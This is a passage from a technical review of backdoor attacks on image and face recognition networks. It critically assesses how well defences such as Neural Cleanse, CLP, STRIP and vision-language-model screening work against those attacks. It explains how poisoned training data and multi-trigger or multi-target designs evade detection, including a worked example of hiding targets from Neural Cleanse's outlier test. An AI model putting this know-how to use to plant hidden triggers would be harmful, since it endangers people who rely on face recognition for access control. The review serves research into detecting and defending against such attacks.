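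A large region could change the answer just by covering what was there. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region's contents replaced by a meaningless pattern such as noise. A trigger should change many answers in the first test, while the meaningless pattern should have little effect in the second. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, SentiNet caught an average of 96.2% of attacks and correctly passed an average of 95.4% of clean images.

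In Sun and colleagues' test of SentiNet, the heat maps highlighted the triggers of BadNets and Blend, but for made-up faces they highlighted the face, as they would for an ordinary photograph. Sun and colleagues conclude that SentiNet fails, but they do not describe pasting the highlighted regions onto other pictures, which is the next step in SentiNet.

Their conclusion is probably still right, because SentiNet assumes a small, localised trigger, and that assumption doesn't hold for makeup across the whole face. If the heat map covers most of a made-up face, pasting that region onto another photograph replaces one person's face with another's. The network would then be likely to identify the result as the pasted person even if the face had no trigger, so the test couldn't distinguish an attack from a clean photograph.

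### Fine-pruning and CLP

Sun and colleagues pruned a late block of layers in each of the three PubFig networks and couldn't remove the backdoor without losing clean accuracy. They mention pruning but not the retraining that should follow it, so they seem to have tested only half the defence.

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) chooses which channels to remove from a network without using any images. A convolutional layer contains many channels, each responding to one kind of visual pattern. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if a small trigger can change the network's answer, some channels must be unusually sensitive to changes in the input. A channel's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in the input that caused it.

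Computing this constant exactly is difficult, but the weights give an upper limit. Within one layer, the limits can be compared using a single number for each channel, the spectral norm σ of its weights, which measures how strongly those weights can amplify a signal. CLP removes a channel if

σ > μ + u · s

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of σ over all channels in the layer. The usual setting is *u* = 3, which removes only extreme outliers. In a small network with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that the channels that responded most to the trigger also tended to have high limits. They report that CLP greatly weakened several kinds of attack with a negligible loss of clean accuracy.

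CLP cut MakeupAttack's success rate to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 0.04% on PubFig and from 97.6% to 0% on VGGFace2. Sun and colleagues count this as MakeupAttack resisting the defence, because the repaired model is useless.

These accuracies are too low for ordinary damage to explain. With 62 people, a network that named the same person for every photograph would still be right about 1.6% of the time. An accuracy of 0.04% is also impossible with 434 test photographs, because it means roughly one correct answer in 2,500. The paper reports testing ResNet-50, yet its starting figures for VGGFace2 almost match its Inception-v3 results. An implementation or measurement error seems at least as likely as makeup being especially resistant to CLP.

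Pruning a clean network in the same way would help settle this, because if its accuracy also collapsed, the backdoor would not be the cause. Raising *u* would remove fewer channels and might preserve recognition, but Sun and colleagues report only the default setting. CLP may also have a more general weakness. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) criticises it for ignoring data, which can reveal how a backdoor behaves.

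### Neural Cleanse in the appendix

In the paper's appendix, Sun and colleagues also test Neural Cleanse. For the target label, it produced masks with a total size below 40 in models with a white-square backdoor and above 160 in models with a makeup backdoor. They conclude that the method recovered facial features instead of the trigger.

But Neural Cleanse compares each label's mask with those of the other labels, and Sun and colleagues ran the search only for the target label. If the other labels needed masks of 500, a mask of 160 could stand out. A size of 160 is only 0.3% of a 224 × 224 picture, and Neural Cleanse's inventors detected the backdoor in one of their own face models from a mask of about that size. The search may well have failed to reconstruct the makeup, but this test doesn't show that Neural Cleanse would have missed the backdoor.

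### From generated makeup to real makeup

All of MakeupAttack's images of faces wearing makeup are computer-generated. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes studies in which makeup artists copied computed designs onto real faces. Those attacks fooled models that had no backdoor, and one aimed only to stop the system recognising the wearer. The studies show that a person can reproduce computed makeup by hand, but not that the result would be accurate enough to activate MakeupAttack's backdoor.

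Fine-tuning may make the trigger harder to copy with real makeup. According to the appendix, the fine-tuned generator produces fainter makeup, and its pictures closely resemble the originals. Part of the trigger may then consist of small pixel changes that cannot be applied as makeup. The version without fine-tuning produces more obvious makeup, which would probably be easier to copy.

Sun and colleagues also don't measure how often ordinary makeup sets off the backdoor. Photographs of celebrities presumably include plenty of makeup, and the high clean accuracy suggests that most of it has no effect. But the attacker uses one particular style, and a person wearing similar makeup might be misidentified as the target.

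### Asking vision-language models to find the trigger

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2025) presents TrueBiometric, a defence that tries to find trigger makeup by examining photographs. The researchers gave each photograph to five vision-language models, which can answer written questions about pictures, and asked them to look for signs of tampering, such as stickers, digitally inserted glasses, noise or "unnatural cosmetic overlays". They read each reply and recorded it as "poisoned" or "clean". TrueBiometric flags a photograph if at least three models find something suspicious.

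They tested it on 100 photographs from each of three datasets. The PubFig set contained ten photographs with makeup triggers and 90 clean ones.

| Model | Triggered photographs missed (of 10) | Clean photographs flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 43 |
| o4-mini-high | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 5 |

The vote also detected all 17 triggered photographs from LFW, another face dataset, and all ten from CIFAR-10, a dataset of objects and animals. It wrongly flagged one of 83 clean photographs from LFW and two of 90 from CIFAR-10. The abstract's claim of 100% accuracy applies to the triggered images, but overall accuracy on PubFig was 95%. The test included only ten makeup photographs, so detecting all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

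On PubFig, voting gave worse results than GPT-4.1 alone. Voting works best when the models make unrelated mistakes, but Grok, Gemini and Claude all flagged the same five clean photographs and outvoted the other two models. Still, voting corrected most of the individual errors, and a defender wouldn't necessarily know in advance which model to trust.

The paper says its method needs little computing because the work grows in proportion to the number of photographs, but it gives no price or time per photograph. Each photograph needs five queries, so checking the 135,000 that Sun and colleagues selected from VGGFace2 would take 675,000 queries. Wahida and colleagues acknowledge that commercial services add delays, usage limits and privacy constraints. Using the method at a door camera would require the four companies behind these models to receive and assess each visitor's photograph while the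 visitor waited.

### Trigger makeup and ordinary makeup

TrueBiometric's models check whether makeup looks unnatural, not whether a face recognition model has learned to respond to it. TrueBiometric therefore cannot directly tell trigger makeup from ordinary makeup, and it could flag a badly edited but harmless portrait or miss a natural-looking trigger.

The makeup in the test was also easier to spot than it should have been. Wahida and colleagues call their attack MakeupAttack, but they didn't use Sun and colleagues' generator, which adapts the makeup to each face and is trained to produce realistic pictures. They used a mask to paste a preset texture onto chosen parts of the face, like a sticker. The ten detections are therefore weak evidence about the original attack.

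The paper doesn't report how many of the clean faces wore noticeable makeup. A fair test would include genuine photographs of people wearing makeup in the same style as the trigger. If the models flagged those too, the system would raise more false alarms for people who wear makeup. Even at the measured rate of 5.6%, it would flag about 56 of every 1,000 legitimate visitors.

In a training set, the label would be a better clue to poisoning than the makeup. MakeupAttack puts the target's name on other people's faces, so a defender could use a separate, trusted face recognition model to check whether all the photographs under one name show the same person. Wahida and colleagues don't ask about identity in their prompt.

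### Correcting the flagged photographs

TrueBiometric corrects the photographs it flags instead of discarding them. It adds noise using projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in many small steps, each making the classifier more likely to give the correct label. The system first finds how large a change each flagged photograph needs, then sets the limit on the noise 5% above the largest. It then repeats the correction within that limit, using 200 steps.

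Wahida and colleagues report that this restored the correct answer for every triggered photograph. They also applied the correction to a sample of clean photographs, where the answers stayed the same and the added noise was close to zero. On that basis, a false alarm would do little harm, because the system would still recognise the person.

The 100% success rate doesn't prove that the noise removed the trigger. Anyone who can compute gradients through a classifier can usually make it give a chosen label, including the correct name, to almost any picture, which is how adversarial examples work. The changes also weren't tiny. On PubFig, the most altered pixel value in each photograph moved by an average of 22% of the full brightness range.

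The researchers measured this success with a classifier trained only on clean data. They don't report a backdoored model's attack success rate before and after the correction, so the experiment doesn't show that the noise would disable a backdoor. Their threat model also assumes that the defender has no verified clean data, so it's unclear where the clean classifier would come from.

The correction also requires the true label. In a training set poisoned as Sun and colleagues describe, the recorded label is the target's name, so the noise would strengthen the false link instead of removing it. A door camera system doesn't have the true label, because its purpose is to identify the visitor. If it used the name the visitor claimed, the correction could make an impostor's photograph match that name even without a backdoor.

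## Backdoors that need several triggers together

A backdoor triggered by a single common feature, such as makeup, a hat or a smile, can be set off by accident. An attacker can make such accidents rarer by requiring several triggers at once. If three independent features each appear on 5% of visitors, only one visitor in 8,000 has all three. Requiring several triggers can also hinder a defender, who may recover one of them and paste it onto a face without activating the backdoor.

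Xue, He and colleagues, who also hid triggers in eyebrows, introduced a backdoor that needs several triggers together in *One-to-N & N-to-One* (2020). In an N-to-One attack, the model is meant to output a single target only when all N triggers are in the picture. The triggers in that version were visible.

### Weak triggers or correct labels

There are two ways to teach a model to respond only when all the triggers are present. One is to add correctly labelled training pictures that contain only some of the triggers, so that training penalises the network for reacting to an incomplete set. The other is to make each trigger too weak to change the answer by itself. Suppose the correct person's score is 5 points above the target's, and each trigger adds 2 points to the target's score. One trigger narrows the gap to 3 points, two narrow it to 1, and three put the target ahead by 1 point.

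Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, hid a weak trigger in each colour channel of a picture (the separate grids of red, green and blue values). Each trigger is a short text. They hid it using the discrete cosine transform, which describes every 8 × 8 block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns. They encoded the text as small changes to that description, which are almost invisible in the picture.

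For each picture they poisoned, the researchers made three copies, each with a trigger in only one channel, and labelled all three as the target. Their training data therefore contains no pictures that would train the model to ignore an incomplete set of triggers.

They tested the attack on two general image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from TinyImageNet, but not on faces. The table gives average attack success rates.

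| Triggers in the test picture | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Green only | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| Blue only | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| All three | 90.2% | 89.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on TinyImageNet. A single trigger activated the backdoor in 25% of pictures, although Xue and colleagues conclude that it can't. The triggers reinforce each other. If each worked independently on a quarter of the pictures, at least one of the three would work on 58% of them (1 − 0.75³), well below the measured 90%.

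This reinforcement almost disappeared in a further CIFAR-10 experiment with longer hidden texts. At a poisoning rate of 3%, all three triggers together succeeded 80.6% of the time and one alone 39.4%. If the three triggers acted independently, the combined rate would be about 78%. At 5%, the highest poisoning rate the researchers tried, the figures were 98.2% and 70.6%. The single-trigger rate should rise with more poisoning, because every poisoned training picture links one trigger to the target. The attacker therefore has to poison enough data for the combination to work, but not so much that the model learns to respond strongly to each trigger alone. The difference between single and combined triggers was clearest with only two channels, where one trigger worked on about 14% of pictures and both together on 87%.

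### Neural Cleanse and the colour channels

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model give every picture the same label, did not detect the N-to-One attack. The highest anomaly index of any label was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on TinyImageNet, both below the detection threshold of 2. The index for a clean model was 1.32.

The need for three triggers may not be why Neural Cleanse missed this attack. It builds its pattern in small steps that each raise the target's score, and each trigger raises that score a little, so the search could find them one by one. Xue and colleagues also trained models in which each channel has its own target and a single trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse missed that version on CIFAR-10 too, with a highest anomaly index of 1.65, although having three targets among ten labels also makes its outlier test less reliable. Its fixed mask and pattern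 probably can't reproduce a text hidden in blocks that differ from picture to picture, however many triggers the attack requires.

On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse did flag the version with three targets. It identified two of the targets, missed the third and wrongly flagged one label that was not a target. The researchers still call the attack robust because the reconstructed patterns looked nothing like the real triggers and the third target remained usable. But a buyer would have had good reason to reject the model.

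### Two people in one photograph

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced the composite attack in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* and tested it on face recognition. The trigger was two particular people in the same photograph. The model recognises either of them normally, but when both appear it names a third person. Correct labels in the training data keep the backdoor from responding to one person alone. Any photographs of the pair work, so the trigger has no fixed pattern. The attacker must control training, as a dishonest training firm would.

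A program makes each poisoned picture by cropping one trigger person's face and pasting it into a photograph of the other, with little overlap between the faces. Pasting leaves an edge, and the network could learn the edge instead of the people. Lin and colleagues therefore also paste together two photographs of the same person, for people throughout the dataset, and keep the correct label. The edge then appears with every name, so it doesn't help the network predict any of them. An extra term in the training loss keeps the feature vectors of the two trigger people and the target apart.

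Lin and colleagues trained only the last three layers of VGG-Face, which are fully connected, to recognise 1,283 people from the YouTube Face dataset. Each pass through the data used 299,983 ordinary photographs, the same number of same-person composites and 467 poisoned pictures. They put the poisoned share at 0.08%, but the attacker has altered about half of the training data if the correctly labelled composites count too. The program generates new poisoned pictures for each pass, so the model sees far more than 467 different ones.

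| Trigger in the test photograph | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two trigger people alone | 86.3% | 99.7% |
| The same two people in the background of someone else's photograph | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Three trigger people | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| Four trigger people | 83.6% | 99.6% |

Clean accuracy without a backdoor was also 99.7%. These tests used 500 images with faces pasted in by the program. The researchers also edited some photographs by hand to look more natural. The attack worked on eight of nine showing only the trigger people and on seven of nine that included another person. Changing the size and position of the pasted faces made little difference.

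Lin and colleagues don't report what happens when one trigger person appears with somebody else. Every training picture of two different people has the target's label, so the model might partly have learned that any two different faces mean the target. Their CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that models don't learn this kind of general rule. The trigger combined an aeroplane with a car to produce the answer "bird", and when the researchers mixed random pairs of classes, "bird" stood out only for mixtures involving those two. They could not complete the same analysis on faces.

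They also trained a version for open-set recognition and tested it on LFW, a dataset of other people's faces. The attack succeeded 80.1% of the time, while ordinary accuracy was 88.6%, too low for an identity check. The researchers give no accuracy for the same model without a backdoor. Training fixed the identities of the trigger people and the target, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work against someone who enrols later.

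### Why one half of the trigger is no use to a scanner

The abstract of the composite attack paper states that neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS, which examines individual neurons, detected any of the backdoors. But the paper reports no completed test of either defence on faces. Neural Cleanse was still searching the 1,283 labels after four days, and the available ABS program worked only on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues had finished a Neural Cleanse search of the same number of labels within hours. Lin and colleagues gave the search a full validation set and ran it ten times with different random starts, which may account for much of the difference.

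On general images, Neural Cleanse finished but found no backdoor. Its average anomaly index was 1.26 for the backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 1.37 for a clean one, and 1.60 and 1.57 for the traffic sign models. Recovering half of this trigger doesn't help the search, because a pattern resembling a car pushes the model towards "car" instead of "bird". A pattern that makes the model classify every picture as "bird" has to contain enough of both trigger classes, or enough of a bird, which makes it about as large as the pattern for a label with no backdoor.

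ABS fails because no single neuron pushes the output towards the target class on every image. In the composite model, neurons that respond to aeroplanes still push it towards "aeroplane", and the model predicts the target only when features of both trigger classes are present. The best pattern ABS reconstructed worked on 22% of images, compared with 24% in a clean model.

This result depended on the correctly labelled composites. Without them, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.8% to 98.4%, but ABS found a pattern that worked on every image, a straight line matching the edge between the two halves of the poisoned pictures. The model had learned this line as a single trigger, which the attacker had not intended.

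Combinations of worn objects also seem harder to find than single ones, judging by Raj and colleagues' small test on face models.

Lin and colleagues propose a defence that mixes pictures from pairs of classes and counts the model's answers. It detected all the backdoored CIFAR-10 models they tried, but the defender has to know how the attacker combined the pictures. A model that recognises 1,283 people has 822,403 possible pairs and about 351 million groups of three. The researchers could not run the method on their face model, where it would have taken more than 11 hours. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which presents a later defence based on activation statistics, reports detecting the composite attack on CIFAR-10 in a test that flagged only the label "bird".

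### A4O: three faint changes to the whole picture

Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, combine three kinds of trigger: a slight warp, faint noise and sharpening. They argue that the more strongly a trigger changes the picture, the more often the attack succeeds and the easier the backdoor is to detect and remove. To test this, they weakened three existing triggers step by step. The attacks succeeded less often, with a steep drop once the triggers became very faint. The experiment didn't measure how easily defences could detect or remove the backdoors.

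If the observation holds, several faint triggers together could be as reliable as one strong trigger, while each remains hard to detect. Vu and colleagues look for the weakest version of each trigger that still succeeds more than 90% of the time in an attack using only that trigger. They then strengthen each one by two thirds so that it survives image processing, and apply the three triggers one after another.

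Triggers chosen by this rule can work alone. On face pictures, each trigger used by itself succeeded at least 93.5% of the time. The warp and the sharpening also passed 90% on both general image datasets, but the noise reached only about 11%.

A4O therefore needs correct labels as well. In "joint mode", some training pictures contain one of the three triggers and keep their true label. This weakens the single triggers, but each still succeeded about 20–40% of the time in the finished models. Joint mode also includes no correctly labelled pictures with two of the three triggers, so training doesn't prevent two from being enough to activate the backdoor. A "noise mode" adds correctly labelled pictures with random variants of the triggers, which teaches the network to respond only to the chosen versions.

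The paper's poisoning rate of 10% covers only the pictures with all three triggers and the target's label. Joint mode and noise mode each apparently alter another 5% of the data per trigger. If so, the attacker would alter 25% of CIFAR-10, where the researchers used only joint mode, and 40% of the other two datasets, where they used both.

### A4O on faces, but not on identities

Vu and colleagues tested A4O on one dataset of faces, CelebA, and two of general images, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They divided the CelebA faces into eight classes according to three attributes (heavy makeup, a smile and a slightly open mouth). The experiments therefore show that A4O can make a model misjudge a person's expression or makeup, but they don't test whether it can make a model misidentify the person.

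The table gives attack success rates before and after the BTI-DBF defence, with clean accuracy in brackets. The last two columns give the AUROC for two other defences, TeCo and MSPC. AUROC is the chance that a defence rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Before defence | After BTI-DBF | TeCo | MSPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
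| CIFAR-10 | 99.96% (94.7%) | 1.8% (79.4%) | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | 99.8% (79.5%) | 9.0% (76.7%) | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% (58.9%) | 0.2% (16.1%) | 0.40 | 0.48 |

BTI-DBF clearly defeated A4O on CelebA, although Vu and colleagues conclude that A4O gets past all the known defences. Attack success fell by about 91 points and clean accuracy by less than three. On CIFAR-10, the repair lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, and it ruined the Tiny-ImageNet model. BTI-DBF first separates the features a model needs for ordinary recognition, then trains a generator, a network that alters pictures, to reproduce the trigger. It may have succeeded because the generator can change the whole picture at once and doesn't have to find the trigger's three parts separately. A second version of A4O, in which a trained generator produces the warp, resisted better and kept a success rate of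 48.4% on CelebA.

TeCo checks how a picture's label changes under different kinds of corruption, such as blur. Its AUROC of 0.16 on CIFAR-10 means that it consistently gave triggered pictures lower suspicion scores than clean ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.84, but a defender would need to know in advance to do this, and it would help little on CelebA. MSPC, which checks whether a label survives scaling of the picture, did slightly better than guessing on both datasets.

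Three of the early defences also failed. Neural Cleanse's index stayed below 2 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, as expected, because the method pastes in a patch and can't warp or sharpen a picture. The researchers left out Tiny-ImageNet because Neural Cleanse also flagged a clean model on that dataset. STRIP produced similar scores for triggered and clean pictures. Fine-pruning had not fully removed the backdoor by the time clean accuracy had dropped ten points.

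The results for RNP, a newer pruning method, are harder to interpret. On CelebA, every model had a clean accuracy of exactly 27.16% after pruning, whether the attack was A4O or a simpler one. The pruned networks were probably giving every face the same label. If that label was the target, the attack success rate would be high whether or not A4O had resisted the defence.

On Tiny-ImageNet, RNP worked less well against A4O than against its separate triggers. It cut the warp's success rate to 6.6% and the sharpening's to almost zero, but left A4O's at 65.9%. Clean accuracy in the A4O model fell to 6.1%, so the defence ruined the model without removing the backdoor. The same three triggers at their original, stronger settings still succeeded every time after RNP, which contradicts the claim that stronger triggers are easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, RNP removed both the stronger version and one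 fainter than A4O, so the paper's evidence for that claim is mixed.

### Every part has to reach the network

Requiring several triggers makes the attack less reliable. If a system detects each of three triggers 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it detects all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). The loss is smaller if the failures coincide, as they may well do, since poor light affects the whole face. In the composite attack, going from two trigger people to four lowered the success rate from 86.3% to 83.6%, whereas independent failures would have lowered it to about 74%.

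Those were digital photographs, and none of the three attacks has results for real faces in front of a camera. Lin and colleagues photographed real scenes, but only to test an object detector that reports a traffic light when someone holds an umbrella overhead. At a door with face recognition, the two people who form the trigger would have to stand in view together, and a system that crops each face before recognising it would separate them.

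The colour-channel triggers and A4O's changes are edits to a digital file, so they suit an attacker who can upload a picture. But according to *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), image compression can destroy triggers hidden in pictures, and many websites compress every upload. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) use triggers that each work alone, so the attack can survive the loss of one.

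## Backdoors with several targets or interchangeable triggers

Most attacks described so far let someone pass as a single person, whom the attacker chose before training. Hou and colleagues imagine a company where face recognition opens the doors and each manager has a separate office. A thief who wants documents from several offices has to pass as several managers, so he needs to choose the target at the moment of use. Hou and colleagues' M-to-N attack lets him do this, and also gives each target several triggers that work separately. A 2020 review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, had already listed both options: several triggers for one label, and several triggers for different labels.

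### One-to-N: the strength of the trigger picks the target

Xue, He and colleagues introduced One-to-N in the same paper as N-to-One, the attack that needs all its triggers at once. One-to-N uses a small square in the bottom right corner of the picture. The square can change the pixels beneath it by different amounts, each with its own target. For example, a model might classify a face as the finance director's if the square is faint and as the chief executive's if it is strong.

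The network has to learn to distinguish the versions, so the attack is sensitive to anything that alters them. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025) measured the effect of intensity on attacks with a single target. On CIFAR-10, the best backdoor trained at one opacity had a success rate of 10.6% at the worst test opacity, about chance level for ten classes. Training with a mix of full and 10% opacity raised this worst case to 92.8%. A One-to-N attacker can't make the trigger this tolerant, because different intensities have to lead to different people. If dim light or compression weakens the square, the model could output the wrong manager's identity.

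Hou and colleagues tested One-to-N with four targets. It succeeded on 99.6% of handwritten digits, 88.2% of pictures from ten ImageNet classes, 87.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 76.3% of traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures was about four percentage points lower than a clean model's. They wrote their own version because the original code wasn't available, so the original might do better.

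### M-to-N: a picture of the target hidden in the photograph

The M-to-N attack has N targets and M triggers for each. To make the triggers, the attacker picks M ordinary training pictures of each target at random and converts them to greyscale. A neural network then hides one of them in a picture of something else, and the attacker labels the result as that target. In the office example, the thief's photograph would contain a faint trace of a manager's portrait.

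Two other networks help to train the one that hides the trigger. A recovery network tries to extract the trigger from the altered picture, which ensures that the trigger is really there. A discriminator tries to tell altered pictures from clean ones. The hiding network itself minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + (1/n) · ‖V(x′) − V(t)‖²

along with the losses from the other two. Here *x* is the original picture, *x′* the altered one and *t* the trigger, while *V* gives *n* feature values from an existing image network. The first term keeps the change small, and the second gives the altered picture some of the trigger's features. On CIFAR-10 with four targets, the average difference between the two pictures corresponds to about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255.

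The recovery network was essential. Without it and the discriminator, the attack succeeded only 11% of the time on CIFAR-10. Using colour triggers instead of greyscale ones reduced success on the ImageNet pictures from 94.2% to 52.7%.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over all triggers and targets. Tests with multiple triggers used ten per target, except on ImageNet, where they used two.

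| Dataset | One target, one trigger | One target, several triggers | Five targets, one trigger each | Five targets, several triggers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 98.8% |

Accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed within about a point of a backdoor-free model's, but it fell by 2.0 to 2.4 points on ImageNet with five targets. Because the success rates are averages, a few weak triggers among the fifty in the largest attacks could go unnoticed.

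Hou and colleagues say that the attack works on multiple targets with only 2% of the training data poisoned. But they tested poisoning rates from 2% to 10% with only one target, using either one or ten triggers. The attack's success rate was above 95% even at 2%. The paper doesn't state the poisoning rate for the multi-target results in the table, so it is unclear how much poisoned data an attack with five targets needs.

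The attacker needs access to the training data but no control over training. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) offers a wider choice of targets, since its attack can make the model assign any picture to any class. According to Hou and colleagues, however, this attack requires close control of training, because the attacker optimises the model and the triggers together.

### Do spare triggers help?

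The main argument for using several triggers per target in an M-to-N backdoor is that a defender has to disable every one to disable the backdoor. Hou and colleagues did not test this by removing some triggers and checking whether the others still worked. The nearest evidence comes from their tests of two repair methods on models with five targets and either one or ten triggers per target.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. After ANP was applied on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 88.9% of the time with one trigger per target and 90.9% with ten. On traffic signs, the rates were 98.9% and 98.4%. The attack therefore resisted ANP with only one trigger per target, and using ten gave it almost no extra protection.

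Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains the suspect model, guided by a second model. It cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to 10.9% with one trigger and 7.7% with ten, but clean accuracy fell from over 93% to about 40%. Hou and colleagues count the attack as resistant to NAD because the repaired model is useless. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 99% to between 7% and 8%.

The results on digits suggest a problem with the tests. Three of the four repaired models had a clean accuracy of exactly 11.35%, which is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so they were probably classifying every picture as a one. Their attack success of about 20% fits this, because a model that always outputs the same one of five targets is correct for a fifth of the triggered pictures. Digits are easy to classify, so poorly chosen settings may explain the collapse better than the backdoor.

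Spare triggers also can't help if one change to the picture damages all of them. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut M-to-N's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 47.7%, while One-to-N still reached 68.3%. M-to-N uses the same network to hide every trigger in the same way, so compression probably weakens them all. M-to-N did much better than One-to-N after rotation (95.1% against 51.7%) and after shrinking with padding (91.6% against 12.9%).

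Detection methods did badly against M-to-N models. Neural Cleanse gave them an average anomaly index below 2, and STRIP passed all the triggered pictures. But Hou and colleagues report similar resistance for different numbers of triggers and targets, so those numbers may not explain why the backdoors evade detection. When they applied the changes made to one picture to another, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 15.3%. The trigger therefore differs from picture to picture, and a fixed patch can't reproduce it.

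### How many targets hide one another

Even with triggers that Neural Cleanse can reconstruct, a large number of targets can defeat its outlier test. Suppose a model has ten identities with mask sizes of 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 52, 53, 55, 56 and 58, and the first five have backdoors. The median is 34, halfway between 16 and 52. The sorted distances from it are 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22 and 24, so the median absolute deviation is 20.5. The smallest mask has an index of

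22 / (1.4826 × 20.5) ≈ 0.7

This is far below the threshold of 2, so the method flags nothing. In the earlier single-target example, a mask of the same size had an index of 9.1.

The protection appears suddenly because a median changes little until about half the values are unusual. If the attacker had not backdoored the fifth identity, and its mask were 57 instead of 16, the median would be 52.5 and the median absolute deviation 5.0. The four backdoored identities would then have indices between 5.1 and 5.5, and the defender would find all of them.

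Real mask sizes vary more, which may be why detection on traffic signs became unreliable once 8 of 43 labels had backdoors. Even at that proportion, an attacker would need about 240 targets in a model that recognises 1,283 people. Evading detection by adding targets is therefore much easier in a model with few labels. A defender who looks at the mask sizes directly may also notice that they fall into two distinct groups.

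### All-to-X: the target depends on who carries the trigger

An all-to-X attack has several targets but only one trigger. The model first recognises who or what is in the picture, and the trigger then makes it give the answer assigned to that class. If everyone wore the same trigger glasses, the model might identify Anna as Ben and Carla as David. An individual attacker therefore cannot choose a target when using the trigger, unlike in One-to-N and M-to-N attacks.

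Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, argue that current defences fail against such attacks because they assume a single target. They tested six defences on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives the attack success rates after the defences were applied.

| Targets | No defence | ABL | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
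|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

ABL and V&B look for pictures that the network learns unusually quickly. With one target, the network only has to link the square to a label, but with ten it also has to recognise the original class, so the poisoned pictures take at least as long to learn as clean ones. IBD and SCALE-UP check whether a prediction stays the same when the defender amplifies the network's parameters or the pixel values. The prediction for a triggered picture is less stable when it depends on the picture's original content. Neural Cleanse fails because no small patch sends every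 picture to the same label, so no label has an unusually small mask.

The results do not show that the attack resists defences in general. Two defences stopped the attack when it had two targets, and fine-pruning stopped it when it had ten. Some results also varied widely between the five repetitions. Fine-pruning against eight targets left an average of 47.1% with a standard deviation of 40.4 points, so it seems to have worked in some runs and failed in others. The results also omit the models' clean accuracy after each defence, so they do not show whether the models were still usable after the successful repairs.

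In the extended version of the paper, the researchers compare all-to-X with One-to-N under IBD. The defence cut One-to-N's success rate to below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets, but cut all-to-X's to that level only with two. They argue that One-to-N is a collection of ordinary backdoors, each linking one version of the trigger to one label. If so, having several targets is not enough to protect an attack against every defence.

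### Choosing which class goes where

All-to-X attacks have been unpopular because they are hard for a model to learn from a small amount of poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the single-target attack succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for five targets and 43.8% for ten. Earlier attacks assigned targets at random or assigned each class the next one on the list. Wang, Tian and colleagues choose the assignments to make the attack easier to learn.

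They first train a substitute model and average its feature vectors for each class, giving class *i* a position Pᵢ. The distance between two classes is

d(i, j) = ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖

K-means then groups similar classes together, with one group per target. A matching algorithm assigns each group a different target to maximise the total distance between classes and their targets. In one solution for two targets, the target was "truck" for cats, dogs and frogs, and "dog" for every other class.

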